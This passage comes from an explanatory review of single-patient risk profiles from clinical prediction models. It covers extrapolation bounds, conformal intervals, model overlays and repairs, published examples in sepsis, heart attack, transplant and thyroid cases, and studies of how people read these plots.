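In the table, the band is narrower at a creatinine of 8.0 than at 4.0, and it almost vanishes at 15, far above any value in the data. All the refits are logistic regressions, so each continues in a straight line in log-odds. Their slopes differ, but every upward slope eventually brings the risk close to 100%. The band keeps widening in log-odds, so that is the better scale for drawing it.

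Refitted trees instead all give flat curves beyond their last split. If that split is at 4.0 in every tree, their predictions for A will mostly lie between about 0.25 and 0.75, and the band will have exactly the same width at 4.1, 8 and 80. In both cases the band shows how much the curve would vary between samples if that type of model were right. It doesn't account for the possibility that the risk continues in some other way.

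Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, express the uncertainty of a prediction as a number of patients, and run into the same problem. Their measure is the number of identical patients whose observed death rate would be as precise as the model's prediction. For logistic regression it is approximately

n = 1 / (V × p × (1 − p))

where p is the predicted risk and V is the variance of the log-odds. In a sample of 1,214 heart-attack patients, 28 arrived in shock. Depending on age, the effective sample size for a patient in shock was between 22 and 56, which tells that patient much more than the figure of 1,214 would.

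For A's curve, the formula gives about 660 patients at a creatinine of 1.2, 46 at 4.0 and 33 at 8.0, but 470 at 15. Thomassen and colleagues note that extreme extrapolation can produce very large values because p × (1 − p) shrinks towards zero. They add that such values make sense if risk really keeps rising and the model is correct. We don't know whether those conditions hold at the end of a profile, so a direct count of patients is safer there.

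### Bounds that widen outside the data

Pfister and Bühlmann replace the model's built-in continuation with an explicit assumption. In its simplest form, the assumption is that the curve's slope outside the data stays between the lowest and highest slopes found inside them. One can draw two lines from the last supported point, one with the lowest slope and one with the highest. If the assumption holds, the true curve must lie between them.

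Suppose a flexible model of the invented data has slopes between −0.1 and 0.9 in log-odds per mg/dL, with the negative slope at very low creatinine, where some patients are frail. We treat 4.4 as the end of the data, where A's log-odds are 0.44. If the slope stays within the same range beyond that point, the log-odds at 8.0, which is 3.6 further on, are between 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08 and 0.44 + 3.24 = 3.68, so the risk is between 0.52 and 0.98. At 15, the risk is between 0.35 and 1.00, whereas the bootstrap band ran from 0.98 to 1.00.

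The full method does this for all inputs together, so the bounds can also widen around unsupported combinations. It computes bounds starting from every training case and keeps the tightest. The slopes have to come from a flexible model, because a logistic regression without curves or interactions has a constant slope on the log-odds scale, so its two lines would coincide and the bounds would have no width.

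To test the method on real data, they predicted the leaf mass of trees from the area of their crowns, and the age of abalone, a shellfish, from body measurements. They sorted each dataset by size into eight groups, hid one group at a time, and predicted it from the others. Ordinary intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained fewer in some of the hidden groups. Intervals based on the bounds avoided this shortfall but were somewhat too wide.

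The results are encouraging, but leaf mass and shell age may change more smoothly with size than the risk of death does with creatinine. Data cannot confirm the assumption outside their range. If an organ compensates up to some point and then fails, the real curve could be steeper past that point than anywhere in the data, and fall outside the bounds.

### What a conformal interval guarantees

Conformal prediction is another popular way to quantify the uncertainty of a model's predictions. It measures the model's errors on a separate group of patients and makes its intervals just wide enough to cover the true outcome for a chosen share of them, such as 90%. For an outcome such as death, the result is usually a set containing "dies", "survives", or both when neither can be ruled out.

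The usual guarantee holds on average over patients like those in the separate set. With 1,000 such patients, a 90% guarantee allows about 100 misses, and all 12 patients with a creatinine above 4.0 could be among them. In Pfister and Bühlmann's tests, conformal intervals also covered too few outcomes in some hidden groups.

Conformal uncertainty can also reflect an intermediate predicted risk rather than a lack of data. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a study of coronary artery disease, found uncertainty mainly among patients with intermediate predicted risks, 60% of whom the method classed as uncertain. A method that behaved this way would probably flag the stretch of A's profile around 4.0, where the risk is near 50%, but not the prediction at 8.0.

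### Overlaying several types of model

Refits of one model extrapolate in the same way, so the obvious remedy is to draw A's profile under models that extrapolate differently. Up to a creatinine of about 4.0, the logistic regression and a reasonable tree should roughly agree. At 8.0, the logistic model predicts 0.93 and the single tree described earlier predicts 0.50, which shows how much the prediction depends on the choice of model. Models that extrapolate in the same way, such as a random forest and boosted trees, can agree at 8.0 simply because both are flat there.

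*Ceteris-paribus Profiles* calls this kind of comparison champion-challenger analysis. In its example, Henry's logistic regression and random forest curves are similar for age. But as the fare increases, the logistic regression curve rises slightly, the random forest curve falls, and the gap between them grows.

Models can also disagree where data are plentiful. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five types of model to 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. All five used the same six inputs and had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. For one patient, the predicted risk was 0.36 with logistic regression, 0.37 with a neural network and 0.03 with a random forest. The individual curves of the random forest and a support vector machine also differed from those of the other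 models.

Those two models were poorly calibrated, which explains part of the disagreement. A team should therefore leave badly calibrated models out of an overlay, or readers will mistake the disagreement they cause for a lack of data. Centring the curves at the patient's observed value also helps, because it removes differences in overall level.

Overlaying curves from different models does not show which is right, and the usual performance measures may not either. Li (2025), in *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice*, simulated over 900,000 datasets from known formulas and compared the true model with alternatives on 25 measures. Adding an irrelevant input made little or no difference to most measures, and leaving out a real cause often made only a fairly small difference. Where the curves differ and there are few patients, it is most honest to show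 the disagreement.

### Repairing the model

If part of a curve is clearly wrong, developers can change the model. Changing only the plot, for instance by smoothing out a dip, would hide the problem and leave the model's predictions unchanged.

One repair is a monotonic constraint, which prevents the predicted risk from falling as the input rises. Common software for boosted trees can apply it during training. In an additive model, developers can also apply it afterwards with the pool adjacent violators algorithm, which Caruana recommends. Wherever the curve falls, the algorithm replaces the neighbouring values with their average, repeating until the curve no longer falls. The constraint would remove the drop in pneumonia risk after age 100.

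The same repair can hide a real pattern. In the invented example of treatment and creatinine, the recorded risks were 20%, 38%, 36% and 29% at values of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Risk fell at the higher values because doctors treated the sickest patients most. With equal numbers of patients at each value, the algorithm changes these risks to 20%, 34%, 34% and 34%. The curve looks medically plausible, but an untreated patient at 8 has a risk of 52%. The repair has removed the sign that treatment was affecting the data and left most of the error. A constraint is also wrong for inputs that are dangerous at both high and low values, such as sodium.

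Editing the shape function by hand allows more precise changes. In one age curve from Caruana's slides, noise added to protect patients' privacy makes age 80 look safer than 77 and 82. Smoothing out this dip removes no medical information. The slides advise handling patterns such as the low predicted risk of patients with asthma by keeping the input during training and editing its term afterwards, so that the developers can see what the model learned.

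Whether a pattern needs repair depends on the model's purpose. Caruana describes the unedited pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, which is part of why patients with asthma do well. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how high a patient's risk would be without that care.

Capping an input, such as creatinine at 4.4, prevents typing errors from producing extreme predictions. But a patient at 9.0 then gets the same predicted risk as they would at 4.4, even if their actual risk is much higher. A warning that the value is outside the supported range would be more informative than a silent cap. After any repair, developers should evaluate the model again and keep the old curve on file with the reason for the change.

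### A rule for drawing the line

A team could combine the cheaper checks in a rule for every profile it displays:

- **Solid** where at least 20 similar patients were in the training data.
- **Dashed** where there were 5 to 19, or where well-calibrated models of different types differ by more than 10 percentage points.
- **Absent** where there were fewer than 5, or where the combination of values is impossible.

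The rule for whether to draw the curve applies at each grid value separately, so the line can stop at a gap in the data and resume beyond it. The dot marking the patient's own prediction always appears, even where the curve is not drawn, because the clinician will see that prediction anyway. Tick marks along the bottom show the values of similar patients.

If only the counts were used, A's curve would be solid around the observed value and up to a creatinine of about 3.0, dashed from there to just below 5.0, and omitted beyond that, including the prediction of 0.93 at 8.0.

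The numbers 20, 5 and 10 are conventions. If the true risk were 50%, the death rate among 20 patients could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so the solid part of the curve can still be inaccurate. Counting patients as similar if their ages are within 15 years, rather than 10, would lengthen the solid part without adding any evidence. The team should settle its definitions before looking at the curves and print them under the plot.

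## How have profiles been used for real patients, and how well do people read them?

Most published profiles of real patients appear near the end of a paper about a new prediction model, where the researchers pick one patient to show how the model behaves. In the four main examples below, the researchers drew the curves after they knew the outcomes, so the curves did not influence anyone's care.

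### A patient with sepsis

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Helps in Understanding the Effect of Fibronectin on Survival* (Lemańska-Perek, Krzyżanowska-Gołąb and colleagues, 2022) studied 122 patients who entered intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Fifty-four died within 28 days. The researchers wanted to know whether fibronectin, a blood protein involved in clotting and wound healing, helps predict who survives. Its median level on admission was 139 mg/L in survivors and 83 mg/L in those who died.

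Their random forest has eight inputs, including fibronectin, age, platelet count and the severity scores SOFA and APACHE II. It predicts the probability of surviving 28 days, so a falling line in its profiles means a worse outlook, unlike in a risk curve.

The patient in the example had needed repeat surgery for a perforated bowel and arrived in septic shock, with a fibronectin of 149.51 mg/L and a SOFA score of 9. The forest predicted a survival probability of 0.764, which is a 24% risk of death. In the profiles, predicted survival fell when fibronectin was lower and when SOFA was even slightly higher. The patient was alive on day 28, but this is weak evidence for the model because more than half of the patients survived.

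Neither the text nor the caption gives the number of patients behind each part of the curves, but the paper's table of patient characteristics offers some idea. Half of the patients had a SOFA score between 8 and 13, so a small rise from 9 stays among common values. A fall in fibronectin to 83 also stays among common values. Each change the team describes, taken alone, is probably well within the range of the data.

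It is less certain that real patients would have the profile's combinations of values. SOFA and APACHE II both use blood pressure, creatinine and level of consciousness, and SOFA also uses the platelet count. The profile raises SOFA while holding APACHE II at 20 and the platelet count at the patient's value. A real patient whose kidneys or circulation got worse would often score higher on both scales, so the curve may understate how far the prediction would fall.

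Lemańska-Perek and colleagues warn that the dataset is small and that the model may have overfitted. The abstract reports an AUC of 0.92 for all the patients, including those in the training data. In repeated tests on held-out patients, the average AUC was 0.85.

Overfitting could also affect the shape of the profile. If a forest's training data include a patient who survived, that outcome raises the predicted survival at the patient's observed values. The effect fades as the input moves away from its observed value, so the curve tends to fall in both directions. The paper doesn't report whether the example patient was in the training data. If the patient was, part of the drop in predicted survival after a small rise in SOFA could come from this effect.

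An attribution for the same patient gives +0.064 for SOFA and +0.45 for fibronectin. The 0.45 is probably a misprint for 0.045, because the prediction is only about 0.2 above the proportion of patients who survived. A reader who took 0.45 literally would expect a much steeper fibronectin curve.

### Two patients with survival curves

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Survival prediction modelling in patients with acute ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, followed 893 people after emergency treatment for a severe type of heart attack, 82 of whom died. The team fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest to the same 11 inputs, and drew profiles from both models for Patient 204. Each panel plots survival against time, with one curve for each of several values of the input and a red curve for the patient's own value.

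Showing two types of model is good practice, but the paper hardly uses the comparison. It explains how to read the panels but doesn't report what any of them shows for this patient.

The published data suggest that some panels need careful reading. Patient 204 had a diastolic blood pressure of 51 mmHg, while the average was 81 with a standard deviation of 16. If the pressures roughly follow a bell curve, only about 29 of the 893 patients had a pressure that low, and at the overall death rate two or three of them would have died. So even the red curve, which shows the patient's real value, may be based on few patients with similar pressures.

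Another panel may contain contradictory inputs. The model uses both the GRACE score, a standard measure of risk after a heart attack, and Killip class, a four-level scale of heart failure that is one of GRACE's eight components. Changing Killip class from I to IV while leaving GRACE at the patient's 181 would be the same mistake as changing creatinine without recalculating eGFR. The paper doesn't mention recalculating GRACE.

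According to an attribution from the Cox model elsewhere in the paper, not having hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) improved Patient 204's chances. Yet 12% of the patients without that diagnosis died, compared with 4% of those with it. The other inputs may reverse the association, or someone may have misread the sign of the attribution. A profile for hyperlipidaemia could have helped by showing which way the model's prediction moves when only that input changes.

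Shi and colleagues prefer the forest, partly because its C-index was 0.941, compared with 0.771 for the Cox model. The C-index is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who died sooner. The paper doesn't describe testing the models on separate patients, so the forest's lead could come largely from fitting its training patients too closely.

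Siddiqui, Al-Musa and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Survival Modeling in Pediatric Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, were more careful to use only information available at the time of prediction. Their data cover 839 children who received blood-forming stem cells at a hospital in Riyadh. One set of models uses only what doctors knew on the day of the transplant. A second set covers the 721 children who were alive and under observation 100 days later, and adds as inputs two complications that could have occurred by then. Of these children, 121 later died.

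Patient 11 was a six-year-old with an inherited haemoglobin disorder who had received bone marrow from a matched donor. The child had developed sinusoidal obstruction syndrome, which blocks small veins in the liver, but not acute graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the recipient. The team drew the child's profiles from a random survival forest in the second set.

Changing the diagnosis affected predicted survival most. The child's own diagnosis gave the highest curve, and cancers and histiocytic disorders, a group of rare immune-cell diseases, gave lower ones. Replacing bone marrow with cord blood or adding graft-versus-host disease also lowered the curve. Age, the only numeric input of the six, made little difference.

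The marks along the bottom of the plots show when children died or left the study. According to the legend, they show where the data best support the predictions, but they reveal sparse periods of follow-up, not sparse values of the input. Only 62 of the 839 children had a histiocytic disorder. If the other characteristics were unrelated to diagnosis, about four of the 62 would also have had the liver complication, a bone marrow graft and no graft-versus-host disease. The curve for Patient 11 with a histiocytic disorder therefore depends heavily on data from children who differ from Patient 11 in other ways.

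The team found the same patterns in a second random survival forest and took this as support for the explanations. Two forests are likely to share many errors, so a Cox model would have been a stronger check. It might also have ranked patients just as well. The abstract gives the main forest a C-index of 0.870, but the results table gives 0.722 when each child's prediction comes only from trees trained without that child, compared with 0.721 for the Cox model.

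### A borderline thyroid nodule

Hürthle cell tumours of the thyroid are malignant if they invade nearby tissue and benign otherwise, but a needle biopsy can't show this invasion, so many patients have surgery just to find out. In *Interpretable machine learning for presurgical differentiation of Hürthle cell carcinoma and adenoma*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on clinical, blood and ultrasound data from such patients. The full dataset had 280 benign and 274 malignant tumours. In a test set of 166 patients, the model misclassified 10 benign tumours as malignant and 9 malignant tumours as benign.

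The team drew a profile for one of the false positives, a patient with a benign 2.2 cm nodule. The model gave a 50.6% probability of cancer, just above the 50% cut-off. With the other inputs fixed, the model would have classified a nodule smaller than 2.0 cm as benign, while beyond 3.5 cm the predicted probability rose sharply to 100%.

The lower part of this curve shows that a difference of 2 or 3 millimetres would have changed the classification. Two ultrasound measurements could easily differ by that much, so a clinician who saw the curve would know not to put much weight on the label "malignant".

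The upper part is harder to believe, because no training set of about 388 patients can justify certainty. Even if it had included 20 patients much like this one but with larger nodules, and all 20 had cancer, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of cancer would extend down to 83%. Size alone isn't the problem, since the average nodule in the study was 3.5 cm across.

It is also unclear which inputs the model used. The paper lists 11, and they don't include the halo sign, a dark rim around the nodule on ultrasound. Yet the explanation of this false positive gives the absence of a halo as one of the main reasons for the high prediction. If the model used all 15 candidate inputs, one of them was nodule volume, which depends on the nodule's dimensions. Varying size while holding volume fixed would then have given the model impossible nodules.

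Another problem is that the text reports no calcification in 76.4% of the benign tumours, while the table gives that percentage for large calcifications. One of the two must have the labels wrong, and the explanation of this patient's prediction depends on which one.

### A breast sample and its neighbours

In a tutorial for cancer researchers, *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions to inform clinical decision making in oncology*, Lu, Swisher and colleagues (2023) trained several models to tell benign from malignant breast masses. They had 698 samples, each with nine characteristics scored from 1 to 10, and used 70% of the samples for training. They then drew a neural network's profile for one malignant sample with a cell-shape score of 5. The predicted probability of cancer rose with the cell-shape score. Readers can use the tutorial to check this profile against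 similar cases, although that wasn't its purpose.

Elsewhere in the tutorial, a different model classifies the same sample from its seven nearest neighbours in the training data, which are listed in a table. Their cell-shape scores run from 1 to 6, and the farthest neighbour is at a distance of 5.5. A training sample that differed from this one only in having a cell shape of 10 would be at a distance of 5, so it would have been in the table. The table has no samples with scores from 7 to 10, so the right-hand end of the profile has no close match in the training data, even if those scores are common among other samples.

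Lu and colleagues warn that profiles can include unrealistic cases. They attribute this to an assumption that inputs don't interact, but it happens because inputs are related in the data, whether or not they interact in the model.

### What the papers claim

Papers often describe profiles in stronger terms than the study supports. The largest jumps in predicted risk come from *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026). One patient's predicted risk of staying in hospital longer than necessary rose from 0.24 to 0.55 when the team added a history of falls, and to 0.86 when they added dementia. The table compares the wording of this paper and the four main examples with what their designs support.

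| Paper | Wording | What the design supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lemańska-Perek and colleagues | "Effect of Fibronectin on Survival" (title) | An association between fibronectin and survival |
| Shi and colleagues | "individualised and precise treatment plans" | Predictions under usual care |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | "counterfactual, patient-specific explanations" | How sensitive the model is to each input |
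| Cao and colleagues | "counterfactual interpretation, instead of a static diagnostic score" | How sensitive the diagnosis is to measured size |
| *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* | "clinical risk instability" | How strongly the model weighs falls and dementia |

The main text of the sepsis paper is worded more carefully than its title, and describes profiles in terms of changes in the prediction. A patient's fibronectin level may reflect how severe the sepsis is, because the body uses up fibronectin in forming clots. If so, giving the patient more fibronectin might do little good, even though the predicted survival would rise.

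Shi and colleagues, who studied heart-attack patients, make the strongest claim but have the weakest evidence for it. They say that their approach can identify the factors that affect a patient's survival and so help doctors plan treatment. But they looked back at patient records from one hospital and didn't compare any treatments. Their most important input, the GRACE score, includes age and whether the patient's heart had stopped on admission, neither of which treatment can change.

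The word "counterfactual" is ambiguous in two of the papers. In machine learning it often means any altered input, but in medicine it usually means what would have happened to the same patient under different circumstances. Siddiqui and colleagues use the word when they describe their plots in the text, but warn against a causal reading in the legend. They also call the input changes clinically plausible, although nobody can change a child's diagnosis from a blood disorder to leukaemia.

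Their results for stem cell source show how much the difference between the two meanings can matter. When the team analyzed that input alone, children who received cord blood died at 3.2 times the rate of those who received bone marrow. When the team adjusted for diagnosis, donor type and other factors, the ratio fell to 1.7 (confidence interval 0.9 to 2.9). Much of the apparent harm from cord blood therefore came from other differences between the children, and factors the team didn't record could explain some of the rest.

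Cao and colleagues give the clearest warnings of the four. Their curve doesn't establish biological causes, they say, and varying size alone may create cases unlike any in the data, because size, calcification and blood supply are often related. The profile is better read as a comparison between different patients' nodules, since measuring 3.6 cm doesn't make a benign nodule malignant.

The delayed-discharge paper uses the term "clinical risk instability" for people whose health seems stable until one risk factor changes, but this instability is mostly a property of the model rather than the patient. Adding dementia raises this patient's predicted risk from 0.24 to 0.86, an increase of about 3 in the log-odds. If dementia has the same weight for everyone, it would raise a 5% risk to 51%, and almost every low-risk patient without dementia would count as unstable. The profile also doesn't show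 how likely this patient is to develop dementia.

### Dragging one patient's values

The examples so far are fixed pictures, but profiles can also be interactive. *Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) introduces a tool called Prospector, which shows each input as a bar. The bar's background colour shows the predicted risk at every value, so the bar is a profile drawn in colour. A circle marks the patient's own value, and the prediction updates immediately as the user drags it along the bar.

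A patient with hundreds of inputs would have hundreds of bars, so the tool can sort the bars by how much changing each input could alter the prediction. It can also mark a suggested change with a white circle. The tool greys out any values that someone has specified as impossible, and if a user tries to select one, the slider snaps back to the last possible value.

Dragging lets a user change two or three inputs together, and so find interactions that separate one-input plots miss. It also makes it easier to reach combinations of values unlike any in the data. Greying out marks only impossible values, so a creatinine of 8 would stay in colour even if no similar patient had one.

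Krause and colleagues explained the dip in their glucose curve with the help of a histogram placed below the average curve for all patients. They don't describe anything similar for the single-patient bars. They also present the bars as a way to find changes that would reduce a high-risk patient's risk, which encourages readers to interpret the bars causally.

The team evaluated Prospector with data scientists who were improving models for detecting diabetes from medical records. This was a sensible test of a tool for finding faults in models, but it gives little evidence of how a doctor would use the sliders while seeing a patient.

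### How well people read the curves

There is little direct evidence about how well people read profiles. In the interviews described at the start, cardiovascular clinicians gave their opinions of a display, but those opinions don't show whether they read it correctly.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports the closest test of how accurately people read profiles, in which 25 people read a related kind of plot. The paper's model can have several curves for one input, each applying under certain conditions on the other inputs. Participants first received instructions on choosing the right curve, reading a contribution from it and allowing for jumps. They then answered multiple-choice questions, and got 83.2% right on five warm-up questions about an artificial model.

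They also answered questions about predicted bicycle rentals, using both the new plots and those of an older additive model that includes pairs of inputs. The difference between the two displays came mainly from one question, which asked how long it takes, as the day goes on, for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals. 40% answered it correctly with one of the displays. A clinician who asks how far creatinine would have to fall to bring the risk below a treatment threshold has a similar task, since both questions require working backwards from a change in the prediction to a change in the input.

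The study can't show which display is better because everyone used the new plots first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The participants also received instructions immediately beforehand, which a busy doctor probably wouldn't have.

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, studied how 12 professional data scientists used an interactive display of an additive model. The display combined a curve for each input with explanations of individual predictions. Participants wanted explanations for different reasons and adapted them to different audiences, often making them simpler but less complete. Several of these preferences would matter in a clinic, but the study was designed mainly to learn how data scientists work rather than to measure how well they read curves.

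Before building the display, the team interviewed nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners to learn which questions users should be able to ask about a model. The resulting list included what-if questions and a question about sparse data: if a model learned mostly from older houses priced between $100,000 and $300,000, can one trust its prediction of $400,000 for a new house? The same problem arises when a risk curve extends beyond the input values of most patients.

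Hohman and colleagues also cite a study of a fraud-detection team that used explanations in its daily work. Different methods gave widely varying explanations, but the experts didn't notice the disagreements and were eager to trust whatever they saw. If doctors behave similarly, they could easily trust a single smooth profile more than they should.

*Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (2021) tested charts that are only loosely related to profiles. Thirty people judged whether a filter on a dataset, such as selecting people with some characteristic, had a strong or weak influence on an outcome. Some charts added a comparison group of records that fell outside the filter but were otherwise similar. The results suggest that this group helped people judge the influence without making the system harder to use. Unlike a profile, which requires invented patients, the comparison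 group uses real records. Clinicians might also benefit from seeing the outcomes of similar patients beside a profile's curve.

None of the user studies described here tested whether readers notice when a curve enters a range with little data, or whether patients understand their own profiles. Researchers could easily run a basic test of the first question by showing one group of clinicians patient A's creatinine curve as a plain solid line, and another group the same curve with tick marks and a dashed end. Both groups would estimate the risk at a creatinine of 8.0 and say how much they would rely on that estimate. If the group shown the tick marks and dashed end were no more cautious than the other, it would be safer to leave out the unsupported part of the curve.

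Whether profiles improve care is a separate question. Lu and colleagues observed in 2023 that researchers had used explanation methods mainly while developing and checking models, and had paid less attention to how these methods affect clinical practice and patients' outcomes.
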